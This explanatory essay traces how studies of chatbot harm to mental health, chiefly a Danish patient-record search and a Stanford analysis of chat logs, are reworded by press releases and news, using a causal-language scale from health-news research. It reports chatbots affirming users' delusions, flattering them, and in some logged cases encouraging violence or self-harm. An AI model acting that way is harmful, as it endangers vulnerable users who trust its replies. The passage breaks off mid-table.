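# How News and Entertainment Report Studies of Chatbot Harm, and What Audiences Believe

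## How a study of chatbot harm reaches the public

AI chatbots are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, that hold conversations in ordinary language. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, says that around half of American adults use them. Psychiatrists and computer scientists study whether these conversations can damage mental health, for instance by feeding a delusion or by answering a suicidal user badly. Few members of the public read that research. They usually hear about it through headlines, television segments or posts, after press officers and reporters have reworded it, sometimes claiming more than the researchers did and sometimes less.

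### One finding, reworded

In November 2025, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, three researchers at Aarhus University, posted *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review is finished. They had searched more than ten million notes in the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read those notes and judged that for 38 patients they were compatible with harm from chatbot use, most often a worsened delusion (11 patients). For 32 patients, the notes described uses that looked helpful.

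A psychiatric journal published the paper in February 2026. Its authors concluded that chatbots "may have a negative impact" on such patients. "May" is a hedge, a word that limits how certain a claim is. They also included a caveat, an explicit statement of what a study cannot show. They wrote that the notes were "by no means, evidence of a causal effect", since nobody knows how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot.

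Aarhus University's press release, *New research*, kept "may worsen" in the headline. Its first sentence made the slightly stronger claim that chatbots "can have" serious negative consequences. The release also kept the caveat about cause, but placed it well down the page, after Østergaard's remark that the cases are "the tip of the iceberg".

News outlets then reported the study differently. PsyPost, a psychology news site, was milder than the release. Its headline "links" ChatGPT to worse symptoms, and the article gives the figure of 38. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) followed the release closely. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that the researchers had found harm particularly from "intensive, prolonged use", with risks that may be "severe or even fatal". Both ideas appear in the paper's opening paragraph, which summarizes worries from earlier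 reports. The study's own results include no data on how long anyone used a chatbot.

Futurism also correctly reported that Østergaard had predicted in 2023 that chatbots could reinforce delusions in people "prone to psychosis". Medical Republic's *Paranoid?*, which matches Futurism's wording almost exactly in places, presented that prediction as the new study's finding. Neuroscience News reprinted the release under a list of key points.

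Two weeks later, the Fortune article *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal* (Gioino, 2026) reported harm in "a very high percentage of case studies" but gave no number. It reported relief from loneliness in "only 32 documented cases out of the nearly 54,000". The count for harm was 38 out of the same total, so the two results that the article made sound far apart differ by six patients.

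*AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) has the wording furthest from the paper's. It is an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Software wrote the entry, and the page labels it as software-written. According to the entry, chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides", but the Aarhus researchers reported no suicides. The entry also draws on lawsuits, and the software seems to have mixed them with the study.

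### The chain

A study of chatbot harm usually starts as a paper or preprint. A university, journal, company or campaign group then summarises it in a press release to attract coverage. The first reporters work from the release and may also consult the paper, and other outlets work from the first reports. Television programmes and social media users shorten the story to a clip or a sentence, and most of their audience will never see the earlier versions.

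Lawmakers also learn about chatbot harm from the news. A staff analysis of a California chatbot bill, *AB 1988* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), opens its passage on "chatbot psychosis" with a summary of a Wall Street Journal article. Some claims go from a study to lawmakers without passing through the news. In November 2025, Baroness Berger told the House of Lords that ChatGPT "is giving British teens dangerous advice" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Her source was a test by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds and no British teenagers took part.

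### What kind of study it was

In a simulated-user test, researchers send a chatbot prepared messages and grade its replies. McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Journey into “AI Psychosis”* describes a London test of eight models that used sixteen scripts, each with twelve messages from a supposed user expressing delusions. Every model went along with the delusions at least some of the time. Such a test shows how a given model responds to particular messages, but it cannot show whether the replies would harm anyone reading them. The results also go out of date quickly. Jonathan Jarry, the article's writer, tried one script on two newer models in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude broke off and urged him to call a crisis line. Gemini directed him to the same London skyscraper as before and, when he continued, advised him where to put his camera.

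Some studies analyze logs of real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. Logs show what the chatbot wrote and what the user wrote next, but not how common such conversations are, especially when everyone in the sample reports harm. In the headline *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), "huge" fits the number of messages better than the number of people.

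The Aarhus study was a patient-record search. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports a larger one from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where researchers classed 28 of 215,712 mental health patients as having "AI psychosis". The term is a media label, not a diagnosis, and refers to delusions or loss of contact with reality after heavy chatbot use. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, are among those who dispute it. The 28 patients make up 0.013% of the Vanderbilt total, fairly close to the 0.02% at Aarhus (11 patients with delusions), given that the two hospital systems used different methods. Record searches show that clinicians are seeing such patients. They cannot establish cause and effect, and they cannot give a true rate because clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots. A headline can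 convey both that such cases are rare and that they are real, as Dolan's (2026) *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* does.

A case report describes one patient in detail. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student with no history of mental illness who, over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, came to believe he had a stock-market method that would protect Europe from American tariffs. A case report can show that the illness followed the chatbot use, but not that the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot. In another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians did not consider the chatbot the primary cause.

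Surveys that ask people about their chatbot use and their state of mind can show that heavier users feel worse. A single survey cannot show which came first, since unhappy people may turn to chatbots more. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 commentary, uses appropriately cautious wording when it says that survey data "suggest" that the amount of use "may be linked" with worse outcomes.

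Of the study designs here, only a randomised trial, which assigns chatbots to participants by chance, directly tests cause and effect. JCOTS describes an experiment with 3,000 people in which those assigned a sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees with and flatters its user, reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. But no ethics board would let researchers try to cause psychosis in volunteers, so a trial cannot directly show whether chatbots cause the severe harms in the headlines.

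Some statistics come from chatbot companies. Gioino cites OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT. The California analysis cites another OpenAI figure, roughly 560,000 weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Figures like these measure the scale of distress among users, by the company's own methods, but not whether the chatbot made any of those people better or worse.

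### How strong is the claim?

To compare wordings, researchers need a ruler. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, built the one that matters most here, a causal-language scale with seven steps. Their own examples concerned wine and cancer. With chatbots and delusions the scale looks like this:

| Step | Name | Example |
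|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statement | The story never relates chatbot use to delusions |
| 2 | No relation | "Chatbot use is unrelated to delusions" |
| 3 | Correlational | "Chatbot use is associated with worse delusions" |
| 4 | Ambiguous | "Chatbot use is linked to worse delusions" |
| 5 | Conditional causal | "Chatbot use might worsen delusions" |
| 6 | Can cause | "Chatbot use can worsen delusions" |
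| 7 | Unconditionally causal | "Chatbot use worsens delusions" |

Sumner and colleagues coded the title and first two sentences of each press release and news story, and the abstract and discussion of each paper. They used the strongest statement in each text. Exaggeration here means a claim in a release or story that is stronger than the strongest matching claim in the paper.

By that rule the Aarhus paper is at step 5 ("may have a negative impact"). The release reaches step 6 in its first sentence, and PsyPost's headline drops to step 4. The OECD entry opens at step 6 ("can worsen"), and its step 7 wording, "has directly led to", appears too far down to count. So the claim did not get steadily stronger as it moved away from the researchers. The wording can also vary within a page. In Harrison Dupré (2026), *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, the headline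 has chatbots that "Appear to Be Causing" serious harms (step 5), while the page's summary uses "can be linked to" (step 4). The headline is also an example of framing, which means selecting some aspects of a matter so that a particular cause, culprit or remedy stands out. Here the culprit is the tech companies, which the headline describes as "Aggressively Pushing" chatbots.

The scale measures only how far a report's wording goes beyond the paper's. Østergaard concluded from a single patient that chatbots "can lead to" severe delusions, which is already step 6, so a reporter who repeated the claim would not count as exaggerating. Sumner and colleagues also restricted the scale to observational studies that report correlations, so applying it to simulated-user tests takes some judgement.

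### Odds ratios

Strength can also go wrong in the numbers. Suppose that 90 of 100 heavy chatbot users sleep badly, and 45 of 100 light users do. Heavy users are then twice as likely to sleep badly. Researchers often report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the number of people with the problem divided by the number without it:

- heavy users: 90 ÷ 10 = 9
- light users: 45 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.82
- odds ratio: 9 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 11

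A reporter who turned that odds ratio into "eleven times as likely" would overstate the result by a factor of more than five. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when the outcome is rare. For example, 2 people in 1,000 against 1 in 1,000 gives an odds ratio of almost exactly 2. The two measures differ widely in Sumner and colleagues' own results. They found exaggerated causal claims in 81% of news stories when the press release had exaggerated and in 18% when it had not, which is 4.5 times as likely but an odds ratio of 20.

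### The news came first

- **October 2024:** The mother of Sewell Setzer III sues Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots. Her son, who was 14, had died by suicide that February after intense attachment to one of them. The family settled in January 2026.
- **Spring 2025:** Accounts of people losing touch with reality after long chatbot conversations spread on Reddit and other platforms, and journalists pick them up.
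- **August 2025:** The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sue OpenAI. "AI psychosis" goes viral as a label. A psychologist at the American Psychological Association tells the Washington Post, in a piece that The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* carries, that there are "just a lot of anecdotal stories".
- **November 2025:** The Aarhus preprint appears. By this time OpenAI faces five wrongful-death suits.
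- **February and March 2026:** The Aarhus paper comes out in its journal, and Moore and colleagues release their chat-log analysis.
- **October 2026:** The Vanderbilt search appears, about ten weeks after JCOTS counted 16 American states with new chatbot laws.

With so little clinical data available, researchers used news reports, so cases began to pass from the press into studies as well as from studies into the press. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard complained of this and asked for proper clinical descriptions to replace "stories from the press". Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, analysed 20 media reports for a paper on chatbots and delusions, which the technology news site DIGIT then covered. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) gathered 36 cases from the media for *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse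 Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*. A few months later, a review, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, listed the whole collection as a single entry, "Case 13", in its table of evidence. Someone who reads the original story, the study and the review could easily count the same patient three times.

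## Press releases and the origin of exaggeration

Researchers at Cardiff University, the group behind the causal-language scale, compared health news stories with the press releases behind them and found that most of the overstatement was already in the releases. People tend to blame the journalist when a health story overstates the research, but the overstatement can often be traced to the people who did the study, because university press officers usually draft releases with the scientists, who approve the final text.

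### How the measurement works

Sumner and colleagues collected the 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. For each release, they found the journal article behind it and the national news coverage that followed, 668 stories in all. Coders filled in the same form for every text. To analyze causal claims, the team used only observational studies, in which researchers don't intervene, and scored each paper, release and news story on the causal-language scale. They then compared news stories whose releases were exaggerated with those whose releases were not.

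*Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"; Schat, Bossema and colleagues, 2018) describes a Dutch case in which a paper found less Parkinson's disease among people in creative occupations. The press release and the news stories claimed that creative work protects against Parkinson's. They all count as exaggerated because the paper found only a correlation. When a newspaper fact-checker asked one of the Parkinson's researchers about the claim, she complained that the news had got her results wrong, but the academic press release had made the same claim.

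The coders compare each news story with the paper, not the press release, so a reporter who copies an overstated release word for word counts as exaggerating. The method can show where an exaggeration first appeared, but not who was careless.

The Cardiff group measUred exaggeration against the paper, even if the paper itself overstated its evidence. If the scientists already wrote "causes" about a correlation, a release that repeats "causes" doesn't count as exaggerated. In a later sample of 168 papers with correlational data, the group estimated that 40% already contained causal claims. Their exaggeration rates are therefore probably too low, if exaggeration means going beyond the evidence rather than just beyond the paper.

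Of the 182 releases about correlational research in 2011, 60 (33%) made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. News stories were exaggerated 81% of the time after an exaggerated release and 18% of the time after any other, which comes to roughly 75 and 30 exaggerated stories. So about seven in ten exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. In the rest, somebody in the newsroom probably added the exaggeration.

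The coders rated two other kinds of claim in the same way. They scored advice on four levels, from none to explicit advice to the reader, and found that 40% of releases exaggerated it. They also found that 36% exaggerated claims about people based on animal or cell studies.

### Repeating the study

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, applied the same coding to 534 releases from eight journals, including Nature and the Lancet. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, returned to the original 20 universities with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015, and this time two people coded every set. Schat and colleagues, who were independent of the Cardiff group, coded 129 Dutch releases and 185 news stories from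 2015 on a slightly shorter scale. For causal claims the results were:

| Releases | Coded by | Releases that exaggerated | News exaggerated, if the release did | News exaggerated, if it did not | Releases with news coverage, exaggerated v. not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK universities, 2011 | Sumner and colleagues, 2014 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 57% v. 50% |
| Journals, 2011 | Sumner and colleagues, 2016 | 21% | 80% | 26% | 66% v. 49% |
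| UK universities, 2014–15 | Bratton and colleagues, 2019 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 57% v. 56% |
| Dutch universities, 2015 | Schat and colleagues, 2018 | 20% | 92% | 6% | 71% v. 49% |

The link between exaggeration in press releases and in news is stable, but the British and Dutch figures for it are not directly comparable. The British figure, 20, is an odds ratio, while the Dutch figure, 16, is a ratio of probabilities. The odds ratio from the Dutch counts is 187. Its exact size means little because only three accurate stories followed exaggerated releases, but the Dutch link is certainly not weaker than the British one.

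Leiden University's press release for the Dutch study was titled *Exaggeration in medical news starts with the press release* (2018). The headline is defensible as a claim about order, since 34 of the 40 exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. But most readers would take it as a claim about cause, and the paper calls its results correlational and "dus geen bewijs" (so no proof) of a causal relation. The release also retells the Parkinson's case and places the causal claim "in the media", without mentioning that the academic press release had made it too.

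The finding on exaggerated advice did not replicate. In 2011, 58% of news stories contained exaggerated advice when the press release did, against 17% when it did not. In 2014–15 the figures were 49% when the release did and 60% when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice explains the failure to replicate. If a study links chocolate to less disease and the press officer adds a warning not to eat too much of it, the coders must record exaggerated advice, because the paper gave none. The same would happen if a release about chatbots included advice for worried readers to call a crisis line. The results on exaggerated advice are too inconsistent to rely on, but those on causal claims have replicated each time.

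### Copying, or a shared temptation

Journalists may copy exaggeration from press releases, but the numbers also fit another explanation, which Sumner and colleagues raise themselves: some findings may be tempting to overstate. A press officer and a reporter who each read a cautious paper on an exciting subject might both drop the "may", without either influencing the other. A paper about chatbots and delusions seems like the kind that anyone would be tempted to overstate.

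Journalists probably do copy from press releases. The Dutch coders noticed that news stories often reproduced the release exactly, and journalists under pressure to write more in less time have a strong incentive to do so.

Reporters also make mistakes of their own. *Improving science literacy in the newsroom* (Berger, Kerkhof and Noske, 2026) tested a short training video on 260 German journalists. Those who watched it wrote correct headlines for 64% of study-based news stories, compared with 36% in the control group. The control group's error rate was much higher than the 6% to 26% of stories that exaggerated after an unexaggerated release, though the measures differ. The video also covered funding, samples, statistics and graphs, so a wrong headline was not necessarily an exaggerated one.

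In interviews for *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020), researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, also described journalists who dropped hedges, turned correlations into causes and added advice that the research did not support. One had seen articles explaining how Instagram could help depressed readers, and objected, "I never said that people who post this content are depressed." These are only the researchers' recollections. When the Cardiff group surveyed scientists, a surprising number admitted that their own press releases went further than the science justified.

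### The trial of altered releases

An experiment can separate copying from shared temptation, because it changes the release while leaving the finding alone. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran one with nine British press offices at universities, journals and funders. The offices sent in their health releases just before publication, 312 in total, and the researchers assigned each at random to one of four groups:

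- **Matched claims (64 releases).** The researchers suggested wording to fit the evidence: "may" or "associated with" for correlations, direct causal language for experiments.
- **A causality statement (79).** They suggested a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. For observational studies this was a caveat.
- **Both changes (80).**
- **Control (89).** They suggested an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

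Press offices could accept, edit or refuse the suggestions. The researchers then collected 2,257 news items and coded them without knowing which group each press release belonged to.

The first analysis compared the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not the press offices used the suggestions. This is the only comparison that directly tests cause and effect, and the differences were small. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested matching wording and 52% when they had not, a statistically significant difference. The figures were 62% and 60% for the main claims in the story and 15% and 10% for causality statements, and neither difference was significant.

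The second analysis grouped the releases by their final content instead of by the random draw, and the gaps were much wider. Main claims in the news matched the evidence 67% of the time when the release's main claim did, and 39% when it did not. Causality statements appeared in 20% of news items when the release had one, and in under 1% when it did not. But this is again a correlation, with the same two explanations as before.

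The randomised comparison showed little difference, mainly because the control releases were already careful. Among releases on observational studies, 82% made cautious main claims without a suggestion to do so, compared with 91% of those that received suggestions. The press offices that joined may have been changing their habits anyway, or they may have been more careful because somebody was watching. They also rejected many of the suggestions.

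If the whole 28-point gap in main claims (67% against 39%) came from journalists following the release, a 9-point improvement in the releases should move the news by roughly 2.5 points. The difference in the randomised trial was 2 points. Causality statements were 23 points more common in the releases where the researchers had suggested them, which should move the news by roughly 4 to 5 points, and the difference in the trial was 5. Both differences are about as large as we would expect if journalists copied the releases, but they are also small enough that chance could have produced them.

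The significant result for headlines came almost entirely from releases that received both changes, where 62% of news headlines matched the evidence. The figure was 49% for releases with matched claims alone, slightly below the control group's 52%. The trial was too small to test such combinations properly, but it doesn't prove that changing "causes" to "may cause" in a release fixes the headline. The results make it more believable that journalists copy claims from releases, without settling how strong the effect is.

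### What exaggeration earns

A press officer might accept some exaggeration to get noticed. In the three British samples, exaggerated causal claims did not get a statistically significant increase in coverage. Among the Dutch releases, however, news outlets picked up 15 of the 21 exaggerated ones and 42 of the 85 others, so exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.04).

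That interval only just excludes 1, the value for no difference. If outlets had ignored one more of those 21 exaggerated releases, the result would no longer have been significant. But the British studies do not rule out a benefit from exaggeration. The figures in the last column of the table point in the same direction in every row. Among the university and journal releases of 2011 combined, outlets covered 57 of 95 exaggerated releases (60%) and 124 of 251 others (49%). Journal releases with exaggerated advice, however, received less coverage than others, 34% against 53%. Overstating causes quite possibly brings a modest increase in coverage, but a large one is unlikely.

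Press officers may also exaggerate dull findings and leave exciting ones alone. If so, exaggeration could help a weak story without the benefit appearing in the totals these comparisons use.

The evidence on caveats is better because some of it is experimental. Among the combined British press releases of 2011, 63% of those with a caveat about cause got coverage, against 47% of those without. In the randomised comparison of the Adams trial, 53% of releases with a suggested causality statement got coverage, against 56% of those without, which was not a significant difference. Coverage was 55% whether or not the claims were matched to the evidence.

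*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) describes a mock newsroom in which journalism students chose which press releases deserved publication. Neither caveats nor hedged headlines affected their choices. When the students explained why they had rejected a release, they rarely mentioned the caveat. The appeal of the topic and the size of the audience mattered more. Although the participants were students, the result agrees with the trial, which used working editors. Bott and colleagues attribute to the Dutch group a small negative link between caveats and coverage, but the published Dutch paper contains no result on caveats.

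So there is little support for the fear that a cautious press release will keep a study out of the news. That fear may still explain why caveats were so rare. Only 14% of the 2011 releases on correlational research included one about causation.

### After 2014

The first Cardiff paper came out in December 2014 and got a lot of attention from press officers. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015. It used a stricter rule than before, counting only "can cause" or a flat causal claim as overstatement, and only if the paper had made no such claim. The rate of overstatement fell from 28% to 13%.

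The title suggests that the academic study deserves credit, though the body of the paper avoids saying so. The samples totaled only 98 releases over the two years, and the confidence intervals overlap (16% to 45% and 6% to 25%). A similar count for 2011 had given 19%, so 2014 may just have been a bad year. The group was also measuring the effect of its own work, although the coders did not know which year a text came from.

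Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, but the change was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues calculated that they could expect a fall only to about 22%, since some reporters exaggerate after a careful release and others tone down a careless one. Better releases would therefore improve the news, but by less than the releases themselves improved.

For *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained software to classify claims and ran it on a much larger sample, 16,431 pairs of papers and press releases from 2008 to 2020. In 6,244 pairs the paper drew only correlational conclusions, and in 22% of those the release made a direct causal claim. The rate declined slowly after 2010, with no sudden drop in 2014 or 2015. The releases came from many countries, so the total could have hidden an improvement in Britain.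 But the gradual decline began years before the Cardiff paper, so it is hard to attribute to that paper.

A recent study suggests that press releases on contested subjects may still exaggerate. *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* (Eagle and Sherry, 2026) examines 61 university releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, the brain disease found in former American football players. As a news subject, the disease resembles chatbot harm because suicides make headlines and the causes are disputed. The causal language was stronger in the release than in the paper's abstract in 39 of the 61 cases, and notably weaker in eight.

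Their method is crude, though. They gave points to words on a list, two for "increase" or "reduce" and one for "risk" or "linked", and averaged the points for each text, regardless of what the sentences meant. The most extreme score in the sample came from a release that contained only one word from the list. The study is better evidence that wording shifts in both directions than of how often it shifts.

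### From health papers to chatbots

None of these samples was about chatbots, and all used journal papers as the baseline. The findings apply best to a study like the one from Aarhus, which had both a journal paper and a university release. That release changed "may" to "can", which counts as overstatement even under the stricter 2020 rule, but it also included a caveat about cause, unlike most of the British releases from 2011.

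The percentages should not be applied to press releases about chatbots, because nobody has coded enough of those to know whether a third of them exaggerate, or a tenth. The finding on coverage probably does hold for chatbot studies, and perhaps more strongly. If editors choose mostly by topic and audience, a study of chatbots and mental illness is already attractive, and its authors have even less to gain from stronger wording.

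Exaggeration is harder to measure for preprints because a preprint can change before a journal accepts it, so the same release might count as exaggerated against one version and not against the other. When researchers announce a preprint in their own posts, there may be no press officer involved, but that may not reduce exaggeration. Journals involve authors less in their releases than universities do, yet journal releases contained exaggeration less often. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern, with exaggeration in 17% of journal releases and 25% of university releases. Universities may compete harder for attention than leading journals do, which would explain the gap without blaming the authors. Whatever its cause, the gap gives no reason to expect scientists to be more careful when they write their own publicity.

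The Cardiff method is even harder to apply to campaign groups, because the same organisation runs the test, writes the report and promotes it. If the report is as strongly worded as the publicity, the method will find no exaggeration, however weak the evidence. These groups can publish without a journal's acceptance, and they want the public to act on their reports.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of ChatGPT shows a different gap between a study and how it is described. Baroness Berger's claim about dangerous advice to British teenagers has little wrong with it on the causal-language scale, since ChatGPT did write the replies. But the claim misidentifies the recipients, who were researchers posing as 13-year-olds.

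The Cardiff group's coding for animal studies fits simulated-user tests much better. Coders marked whether a text was openly about animals, implied that it was about people, or stated that it was. For a simulated-user test, the matching levels would be a researcher posing as a teenager, an unspecified "user" and an actual teenager. Baroness Berger's sentence in the Lords would be coded as describing an actual teenager, although the test used a researcher posing as one. The test still has some value, because a real 13-year-old who typed the same messages might well have received similar replies. But it doesn't show how many 13-year-olds type such messages or what happens to them afterwards.

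This kind of overstatement can also be reduced. From 2014, most of the British universities in the sample signed an agreement to mention animals in releases about animal research. The share of releases that presented animal findings as human ones fell from 36% in 2011 to 21% in 2014–15, which Bratton and colleagues think was probably due to the agreement. Universities had sometimes left the animals out to avoid drawing attention to their laboratories, so not every omission was an attempt to exaggerate. A campaign group or a university could follow a similar rule for chatbot studies, for example by writing "researchers posing as teenagers" in the first sentence of a release.

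The method also doesn't fit press releases from law firms and companies. A law firm that announces a lawsuit is summarising its client's allegations, and there may be no study to compare them with. A chatbot company usually has an interest in making harm sound smaller, but the Cardiff coders counted only claims that grew stronger. If a company's researchers found that a chatbot "can worsen" delusions and its press office wrote that the two "may be linked", the coders would record no exaggeration. To catch the change, they would also have to count claims that grew weaker.

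## Two preprints followed from posting to headline

The Cardiff researchers always had a press release to compare with the paper and the news coverage. Preprints often reach reporters without one, and a preprint's own wording may already go beyond its evidence. Two preprints, from Stanford University in March 2026 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in June 2025, were heavily covered, and there are enough records to work out who changed what.

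### What the Stanford team counted

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who reported harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the team could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT with a reputation for flattery. One participant's logs make up 31% of all the messages, and five people supplied only one conversation each.

The researchers drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as suicidal thoughts from the user or a claim of sentience from the chatbot. They had a language model apply the codes, since no team could closely read that much text. As a check, three of the researchers judged each of 560 messages without seeing the model's labels. The model's labels matched the human majority on 78% of them. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was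 0.57. The human readers scored 0.61 among themselves on a similar measure, so part of the disagreement probably arises because some codes are hard for anyone to apply.

The software tended to apply codes too often, though. In the half of the check that used randomly chosen messages, the software marked 49 as matching the code in question, while the human majority marked 25. If that ratio holds for the whole collection, many of the study's percentages are too high. For example, the paper reports that chatbots ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages. In the check, human readers agreed with the software on only 4 of the 13 messages it had given that code.

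The authors acknowledge most of these limits. They call the sample small, write that such experiences "may be rare", and state, "Our work shows correlations". They had no diagnoses or medical outcomes. They also recommend "a healthy uncertainty around claims of proportion based on LLM annotators" (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of software behind chatbots). Reporters mostly quoted the proportions and left out the uncertainty.

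The sample suits the study's purpose, which is to find out what happens in conversations that go badly. But the team had no comparison group, so we can't learn from the logs how often chatbots talk the same way to people who come to no harm.

### Drift inside the paper

Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience occur much more often in longer conversations. In the abstract, the authors write cautiously that these topics "could promote or result from" heavy use, but in the conclusion they write that "Relational themes promoted extremely long conversations". The wording moves from step 5 to step 7 on the causal-language scale.

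The evidence for both sentences comes from a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with another. For every message, the team counted how many messages remained in the conversation, then compared messages that had a given code with messages at the same relative position that did not. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a romantic message. This could be because chatbots keep people talking by declaring love, or because people who are inclined to talk longer end up exchanging more romantic messages, and the regression can't distinguish between these explanations.

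Harrison Dupré wrote that claims of sentience and intimacy "were found to double user engagement". Under the Cardiff rule, her causal wording for a correlation doesn't count as exaggeration, because the paper's own strongest statement is just as strong. Her article also quotes the first author, Jared Moore, who said more carefully that the conversations after such messages "tended to be about twice as long".

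Another error went from the paper to the news almost unchanged. The paper describes restating what the user had said as the most common form of sycophancy, found in 36.3% of the chatbot's messages. But its own results show praise and encouragement in 65% of messages and the code for grand significance in 37.5%. The team's web summary repeats the error, and Harrison Dupré quoted it from there.

The paper's most consequential inconsistency concerns violence. A figure caption gives 33.3% as the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged a user's violent thoughts, while the main text gives 17% for "encouraging or facilitating violence." Readers could therefore come away with either figure.

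The authors thank three anonymous reviewers in the preprint, so both figures passed at least one round of peer review. The paper then appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, an academic meeting on the social effects of computing. The web summary by Moore and colleagues cites the conference version and gives only the 33.3% figure.

### What the percentages rest on

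Of the 391,562 messages, the team confirmed only 69 in which users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts and 82 in which they expressed violent thoughts about others. These counts are more reliable than most in the study because two of the researchers read every message the software had flagged and removed the errors, including 51 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

The percentages for the chatbot's replies take more explaining. "In 33.3% of cases" means that at least one of the three messages after the user's message had the code for encouraging or facilitating violence. The team's formula also adds two imaginary cases to the real ones, to stop tiny samples from giving extreme results. For codes this rare, both imaginary cases count almost entirely as cases without such a reply. So with 82 violent messages, 33.3% works out as 28 ÷ 84. The other percentages give whole numbers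 in the same way:

| User's message | Chatbot's response within three messages | Published figure | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent thoughts (82) | Acknowledged the feelings | 59.6% | 50 |
| | Encouraged or facilitated violence | 33.3% | 28 |
| | Discouraged violence | 16.7% | 14 |
| Suicidal thoughts (69) | Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 47 |
| | Discouraged self-harm or gave outside resources | 56.4% | 40 |
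| | Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% | 7 |

The stray 17% probably appeared because the authors put the figure for discouraging violence (14 of 82, or 17%) where the figure for encouraging it belonged.

Even 28 may be too many, because the researchers hand-checked the users' violent messages but not all of the replies to them. In the validation check, human readers agreed with the software on only three of the ten messages it had flagged as facilitating violence. At that error rate, the 28 would fall to about eight. The rate may well not apply here, since those ten messages came from the whole collection, and a flagged reply to someone who has just threatened violence is more likely to be a real case. The codes for discouraging violence and for facilitating self-harm were equally unreliable in the check, so those figures are uncertain too.

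The cases were also concentrated among a few participants. Only two of the 19 wrote five or more violent messages, and only three wrote five or more suicidal ones. When someone sends several violent messages in a row, one bad reply can count as a bad response to more than one of them.

Some of the replies were dangerous, whatever the right percentage is. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and told him that if he still wanted to "burn them" after that, he should do it with her beside him. One participant, who believed that an AI company was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot. These cases justify concern about the product, but they don't support a general claim about what chatbots do a third of the time.

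### What reporters worked from

The web summary largely served as a press release. It has no limitations section, though it includes the advice about uncertain proportions. Its wording can be traced in news coverage because it adds "actively" to the paper's description of chatbots encouraging or facilitating violence. Harrison Dupré quoted the summary's phrase "actively encouraged or facilitated", and The Logic, a Canadian business news site, used nearly the same words.

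Other reporters worked from the Financial Times, which covered the study on 18 March 2026. Singh, in *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study*, summarised that story for India's Business Standard the same day. Small (2026), in *Stanford Researchers Analyzed 391,562 AI Chatbot Messages. What They Found Is Disturbing*, covered the study for Entrepreneur magazine. Awesome Capital's *Chatbots fueling delusions, self-harm and unhealthy emotional attachments in users* (2026) is a blog's copy of a New York Post story, which called the study a "bombshell". The main figures changed from one version to the next:

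| Version | Sycophantic replies | Violence encouraged | Who or what the team studied |
|---|---|---|---|
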